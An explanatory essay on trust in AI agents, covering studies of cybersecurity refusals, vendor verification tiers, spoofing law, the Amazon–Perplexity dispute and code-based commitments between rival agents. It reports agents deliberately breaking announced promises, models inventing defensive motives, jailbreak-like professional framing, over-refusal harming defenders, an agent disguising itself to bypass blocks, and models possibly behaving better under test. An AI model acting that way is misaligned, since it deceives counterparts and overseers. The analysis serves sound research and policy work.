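Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. They asked eight newer models, running as agents, to find weaknesses in what looked like the websites of real power companies, hospitals, airports and public bodies. The researchers had added the insecure pages themselves. Six of the models refused in at most 5% of runs, GPT-5.1 Codex in 21% and GPT-5.2 in 62%.

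The same models could be much stricter. In another test, they received a short request to attack a simple practice page behind a real organisation's address, and five of the eight refused 85% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these requests but none in the first test.

One important difference was that the first test's prompt presented the work as a formal security assessment with written limits, and the second's didn't. The second prompt, a short request, also included an instruction to exploit any weakness as fully as possible, so the framing wasn't the only difference. But the models' own explanations also suggest that the framing mattered. In a third test, Jones and colleagues asked the models to plan an assessment of live websites without attacking anything, then asked why they had agreed. Most cited the written limits. In 69% of the explanations, they also cited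 a defensive purpose, which the prompt had never mentioned.

When the models explained their decisions afterwards, they supplied a good motive for a user who hadn't claimed one. This is worrying, even though an explanation given afterwards doesn't prove what caused a decision. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes apologised for having helped and asked for documents proving authorization. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone could forge such documents.

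The two studies are compatible. They used models from different years, and Campbell's students typed single questions while Jones's agents received a complete professional brief. In both, the models seem to have judged permission by how the request was written. They may therefore refuse a student who mentions real permission in passing and help a stranger who writes like a consultant. Neither study gave the same models the same tasks with no claim of permission, a brief claim and a formal document, which a proper test would require.

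If this explanation is right, the models are responding to professional wording, which is poor evidence of authorization. Anyone can copy a professional brief in a minute, and an attacker has more reason to study which wording works than a student in the middle of a competition does.

### What a free claim is worth

An unsupported claim of authorization is cheap talk, so a model has good reason to discount it. Suspicion could even be justified by the statistics. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of the people asking for a certain kind of help are honest. If 60% of attackers say they have permission but only 20% of honest users do, the chance that someone making the claim is honest falls to 75%:

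(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

By the same calculation, the chance of honesty rises to about 95% for a user who doesn't claim authorization. An attacker who learns this will leave the claim out. The penalty then falls on honest users who don't know to keep quiet, and the model loses context that might have helped it do the job safely.

Refusals could harm defenders more when the request comes from a software agent. Campbell and colleagues note that a defensive agent's standing instructions are likely to state its role and authority. A person who is refused can reword the question, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing and leave a system exposed.

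A model can discount a user's claim of authorization and still use the other details they give. If a user says that a test covers only a practice server, the model should refuse to touch the live one. It can safely believe this limit because an attacker gains nothing by inventing a limit that the model will enforce. The model can also check whether the rest of the request fits the user's account, as Claude did with the deleted logs, provided that it then acts on what it finds.

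For much defensive work, a model's decision to help shouldn't depend on the user's claim of authorization. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its stated intent. The framework has five criteria: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Most of the paper's authors work at Irregular, the company that supplied the environment for Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

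This approach would probably have helped Hugging Face, because an explanation of what a recorded command did is much more useful to the victim than to the intruder who wrote it. But it isn't enough for the hardest requests, such as one for a working attack on a live server. That attack is equally useful to a penetration tester and a thief, so the model needs better evidence of who is asking.

### Proof from outside the conversation

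OpenAI and Anthropic now collect some of that evidence before the conversation starts. If the evidence is sufficient, the company loosens the safeguards on that user's account. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who may use them.

OpenAI began its programme in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and has since renamed it Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers. The table shows both programmes as of around the start of December 2026.

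| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models | None published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general ones | None published |
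| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, and account security | Incident response, malware analysis and checking for vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also a record of security work, background checks and controls on network traffic | Penetration testing and writing attack tools | Two weeks, but currently longer |
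| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also proof of permission to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids | None |

The same request can now get different answers depending on which version of a model the user has access to. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working demonstration of a published security flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines, but the version for verified users writes it. When the user asks to try the demonstration on a live system, the version for verified users also declines, and only the specialised model goes ahead.

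Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, barely changes how many of the most dangerous requests the model completes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced tasks with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue removed the external filters, but the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These figures come from OpenAI's own test and don't measure how often ordinary defensive work, such as Hugging Face's, still gets blocked.

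Verification makes lying harder and riskier, because an attacker needs a convincing identity and can lose the account. It probably does more to stop a lone criminal than a government, because a state-backed group like the one that deceived Claude can register a company, wait a year and hire certified staff.

### Getting approval in an emergency

A company that applies after discovering a break-in may be too late. Anthropic aims to process applications for Defense Access, the tier that covers incident response, within two days. It was quoting seven business days earlier in the autumn, but even two days is too long for a case like Hugging Face's, which needed its answers within hours. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, though one case is weak evidence of what others can expect.

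Approval may not solve the problem immediately either. At many companies, an administrator has to turn on access for particular teams or projects, and both developers warn that some blocks will remain. In August, OpenAI did not let applicants who failed verification retry or appeal. It also said it had removed some individuals' access while correcting its own error, and told them to apply again.

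Defenders should therefore enrol in advance. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, which also avoids a conflict over privacy. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, whereas Hugging Face was glad to keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. A small company may not have the hardware or staff to follow that advice, so it needs quick approval from an outside provider more.

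### Who gets left out

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both have to decide who can use their models for cyber defense, although OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company shouldn't centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing, however good their record. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms without the usual accreditation, but they must have been registered for at least a year, provide evidence of recent work and employ at least two certified testers, so a capable tester working alone can't qualify.

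Defenders outside the United States face further uncertainty. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team can't change its country's laws and may need help most where the government is least trustworthy.

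Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with banks' checks on their customers. Banks learn what is normal for a customer so that anything unusual stands out. A penetration tester's normal work looks malicious, so the comparison works only if Anthropic judges testers against other testers.

People whom both companies turn away can still use open-weight models. Attackers can too, which limits how much the exclusions improve safety. Verification can mainly control access to the strongest closed models. That control may be valuable while those models are ahead, but its limits are a reason to keep the lower tiers easy to join.

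### Borrowed and stolen accounts

An approved account has fewer safeguards than an ordinary one, which makes it more valuable to a thief, so both companies have tightened security. Individuals in OpenAI's programme must use a physical security key, which, unlike a password, a thief can't trick them into revealing. Anthropic currently lets organisations with Defense Access use API keys (passwords that software uses to reach a model) only if the keys expire within seven days. From 15 December, it won't allow API keys for Defense Access at all.

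These measures protect the sign-in better than the session that follows. An intruder who controls a computer on which an employee is already signed in may be able to use the model as that employee, and a dishonest employee already has access. The company can catch either of them only by watching what the account does, which is also how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign. It should therefore keep monitoring accounts after verifying them, and give a sudden change in an account's behaviour more weight than its approval.

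### A verified user is not a verified target

Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show whether the user is allowed to test the target, which is what matters most to the target's owner. OpenAI states that Daybreak doesn't authorize anyone to test systems that they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. This makes the user responsible for being allowed to run the test, but it doesn't help the model determine whether they are. In OpenAI's published example of the live test, the user names an address without saying who owns it, and the specialised model proceeds without asking.

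OpenAI acknowledged the gap when it published that example, writing that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Anthropic goes a little further for companies' in-house testing teams and government teams. To get Red Team Access, they must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about the team's general practice, and it doesn't show that a particular test was approved. Coalfire, the security company in the Iowa courthouse dispute, could probably have passed these checks, and so could Anthropic's own evaluation team, whose agents broke into outsiders' systems.

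OpenAI advises customers to list the systems that a test covers and to enforce the list with permission settings. This can stop an agent from acting on systems outside the list, but the customer writes the list, so it can't stop a customer who lies or is mistaken about who owns a system. A token signed by the target's owner would guard against both lies and mistakes, as long as ordinary software checks it before the model starts work. If the model only reads in its prompt that the token is valid, it is still relying on the user's word.

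## What can competing agents credibly tell each other?

A penetration tester can get permission from the target's owner, but competitors don't ask each other for permission to compete. A trading program tries to profit at other traders' expense, and a purchasing agent tries to push a seller's price down. Neither can honestly tell the other side that it means no harm. At most, it can show that it competes within the rules, and the other side has reason to doubt even that, since a cheat would make the same claim.

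### Orders that a trader doesn't want filled

On an electronic exchange, traders can see how much others are offering to buy or sell at each price. Suppose a trader wants to buy ten contracts cheaply. The trader places a small order to buy just below the current price and a very large order to sell just above it. Other traders take the large order as a sign that the price is about to fall, so they accept less for their own contracts. One of them sells to the trader at the lower price, and the trader cancels the large order before anyone accepts it.

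This is spoofing under US commodities law, which defines it as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Cancelling an order is legal, and honest automated traders do it constantly as prices move. The offence therefore depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, which nobody can observe directly.

Michael Coscia was the first person criminally convicted of spoofing. He commissioned a program to place small and large orders on opposite sides of the market at the same time. Prosecutors said he made $1.4 million this way over ten weeks in 2011, according to The Hedge Fund Journal. He received a three-year sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017).

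The court relied heavily on his trading record. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, reports that about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange led to a trade, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The legal site LexBlog notes that only 0.57% of the large orders stayed on the market for more than a second. His order-to-trade ratio, which compares the size of a trader's orders with the size of the resulting trades, was 1,592%, while the usual range was 91% to 264%.

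According to Midpage, a legal research service, Coscia argued that anyone could have accepted his large orders while they were open, and that fast traders often cancel orders. Both points are fair, and a large order is also harder to fill than a small one, so the figures alone might have left some doubt. But his programmer testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy". The program also cancelled the large orders as soon as anyone accepted part of one, whereas a trader who wanted to sell would have welcomed a partial sale.

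Prosecutors also had witnesses in a later case against three former JPMorgan precious-metals traders. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, colleagues said the defendants had taught them to spoof and got angry when somebody accepted a decoy order. Before an internal review, one defendant reminded a witness that "every order we placed, we intended to trade". An AI agent can claim honest intent as easily as a trader can.

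A trading agent that learns by trial and error might leave no such witnesses. If its training rewards profit, it could discover decoy orders without anyone asking for them, and its developers could truthfully say they never planned to cancel anything. Other traders would lose just as much. The legal definition also seems to cover some trading that the industry accepts, as Zwirb argues in *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing*, which is a problem for honest firms. Both problems are reasons to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

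An honest automated trader could point to the exchange's record of its orders, which the trader can't edit. The record would show whether its large orders lead to trades about as often as similar orders from other firms. The trader could also give the exchange its cancellation rules in advance, such as "cancel if the price moves by two steps", and let an auditor check that it follows them. A rule like "cancel when the small order on the other side goes through" would expose a spoofer.

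A minimum resting time would go further, requiring every order to stay open for, say, one second. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decoy earns the spoofer 500 by moving the price but costs 5,000 if someone accepts it. The decoy is profitable on average as long as the chance of acceptance is below 10%. At Coscia's rate of 0.08%, the expected loss is 4. If the longer wait raised the chance to 15%, the expected loss would be 750, and the decoy would no longer be worth placing.

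The rule would also burden honest traders. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day needs to withdraw its prices when news breaks, and if it can't, it will protect itself by offering worse prices. A spoofer might also move the decoy further from the current price, where fewer people would accept it, though it would fool fewer people too.

### When giving a name means being shut out

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The user's browser carries these out, so Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's computer.

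In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer complained that Perplexity's agent, Comet, presented itself to Amazon's store as Google's Chrome browser. In August 2025, Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon says it needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can protect customers' accounts, particularly since a malicious web page can hijack Comet. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

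Perplexity told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon has a lot to lose, because a shopping agent can ignore sponsored products. Its advertising revenue was $68 billion last year, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

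*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, partly defends the false name. Websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so smaller browsers such as Vivaldi also pass themselves off as Chrome. The post adds that if a store's terms can dictate which software a customer uses, they could also forbid ad blockers. This is a good argument for letting customers choose their tools, but a weaker defence of what Perplexity did. Vivaldi uses Chrome's name so that pages display properly, whereas Perplexity kept using it after Amazon had specifically asked it to stop.

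In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, but the order never took effect because of the appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on 4 August. The federal hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's store. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). At a hearing in June, a judge had asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not have to answer that question because it treated the user as the one who acts.

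The ruling is narrow. It might have gone the other way if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

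That weekend, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon objected partly because Muse didn't identify itself. But Amazon wants agents to respect a store's decision to exclude them as well as to operate openly, and it is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. An agent that identifies itself to Amazon is therefore easier to block. Muse seems to have started signing its web requests about three weeks later, which should help any store that wants to block it.

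An operator that expects a site to exclude its agent has a reason to hide it, even if the agent is only making an ordinary purchase. On a site that turns all agents away, an agent's failure to identify itself is therefore weak evidence of malice. A store could change this by promising to admit identified agents on published terms, such as a limit on requests, and to exclude them only for breaking those terms. Honest agents would then benefit from identifying themselves, so hiding would be more suspicious. Amazon may reasonably prefer to admit no agents, but then it can't expect honest operators to be eager to identify themselves.

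Identifying the agent wouldn't settle the underlying dispute either. The customer has permitted the agent to shop, but the store hasn't. They disagree about whose permission counts, as the two sides did at the Iowa courthouse.

### A promise written in code

Rivals sometimes both do better by cooperating, but neither can trust the other to do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

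| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A promise to cooperate doesn't help, because a player who has made one still gains by breaking it.

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. Suppose A submits this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If B submits the same code, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch programs.

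Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines it as a pair of programs, π₁* and π₂*, in which neither player can do better by submitting a different one. For player 1, with payoff U₁, this means

U₁(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ U₁(π₁, π₂*) for every permitted program π₁,

and the same holds for player 2. Two programs that always defect also meet this condition, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

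Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since one extra space in B's copy makes both sides defect. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes later designs that avoid this. In one, a program cooperates unconditionally in a small share of games, say 5%. In the rest, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always end up cooperating, even if different people wrote them, because every chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates unconditionally. Against this design, a program that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

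Reading a program written by someone else is harder in practice. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

### How language models keep their promises

Language models can now write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models submitted programs for repeated two-player games, and each program received the opponent's code as input. The models wrote programs that parsed that code and adapted their strategy to it.

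Competing agents are much less dependable when they only exchange promises. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models in six ten-round games, both in groups where every agent ran the same model and in mixed groups. In every round, each agent wrote down a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. This let the researchers distinguish agents that changed their minds from agents that had never meant to keep their word.

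Most broken announcements were premeditated. In the conditions with the most deception, the agent's private plan already included the deviation in more than 90% of broken announcements. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word nearly every time in another, so an agent's good record in one kind of negotiation may be weak evidence of how honest it will be in the next.

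In mixed groups, some models treated an announcement as binding while others treated it as non-binding. Repeated play didn't remove the resulting differences in payoff, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Greater ability may not help either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-round games.

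### Why a rival can't just read the weights

An AI company could, in principle, show a rival its agent's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The rival would learn much less from them than from Tennenholtz's program. Anyone can follow that program's two possible outcomes by hand, but no one can work out when a large model will cooperate by reading its weights. Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity can't yet settle such questions, as Anthropic found when it examined Mythos 5.

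The rival could run the model many times instead. If the model cooperated in all of 1,000 independent trials, the rival could be about 95% confident that it defects less than 0.3% of the time. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 15 defections in 5,000 real decisions. The estimate assumes that the real decisions resemble the trials and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

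The weights are also only part of the agent. Two copies of one model can behave very differently if their owners instruct them differently, so checking that the weights match can't replace Tennenholtz's check that the programs match. The rival would also need to see the prompt, memory and tools, and have proof that the agent it inspected is the one it will face.

It is better for the model to write a short program that makes the move, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. The rival can then read the program without having to understand the model that wrote it. Someone both sides trust has to run the two programs, and neither model can be allowed to override its own.

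### Promises that a rival can check

Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating a supply contract. "We will treat you fairly" is useless as a commitment because the two sides could always dispute whether it was broken. "We won't show your price to other bidders" is clearer, but the other side may never find out about a breach. "This offer stays open until noon on Friday" is better because both sides can see whether it does, and the platform they are using can stop anyone from withdrawing it early.

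The agent also has to be able to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they cannot deliver. An agent that keeps no memory between conversations might sincerely offer a discount on next month's order and then forget it by the time the order comes. The other side should ask for a record of the promise that outlasts the conversation and binds the agent's company.

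Even a promise about visible conduct can fail if the party that made it can hide what it does. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon says that in November 2024 Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. Amazon alleges that Perplexity later sent them back disguised as Chrome. If so, Amazon had to detect the breach in its own traffic, and could then enforce the promise only with a technical block and a lawsuit. An exchange, by contrast, can enforce a resting time without having to detect breaches, because every order passes through its system.

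*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a benchmark that compares four ways of sustaining cooperation between agents: repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts. Repeated play and reputation do little to restrain an operator that can start again under another name, so agents that don't know each other will mostly need a mediator or a contract that binds the principal.

Credible promises between rivals can harm everyone else. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops, "cooperate" could mean keeping prices high, and Tennenholtz's program would let them maintain a cartel without trusting each other. Whoever runs the programs should therefore let a competition regulator read them too.
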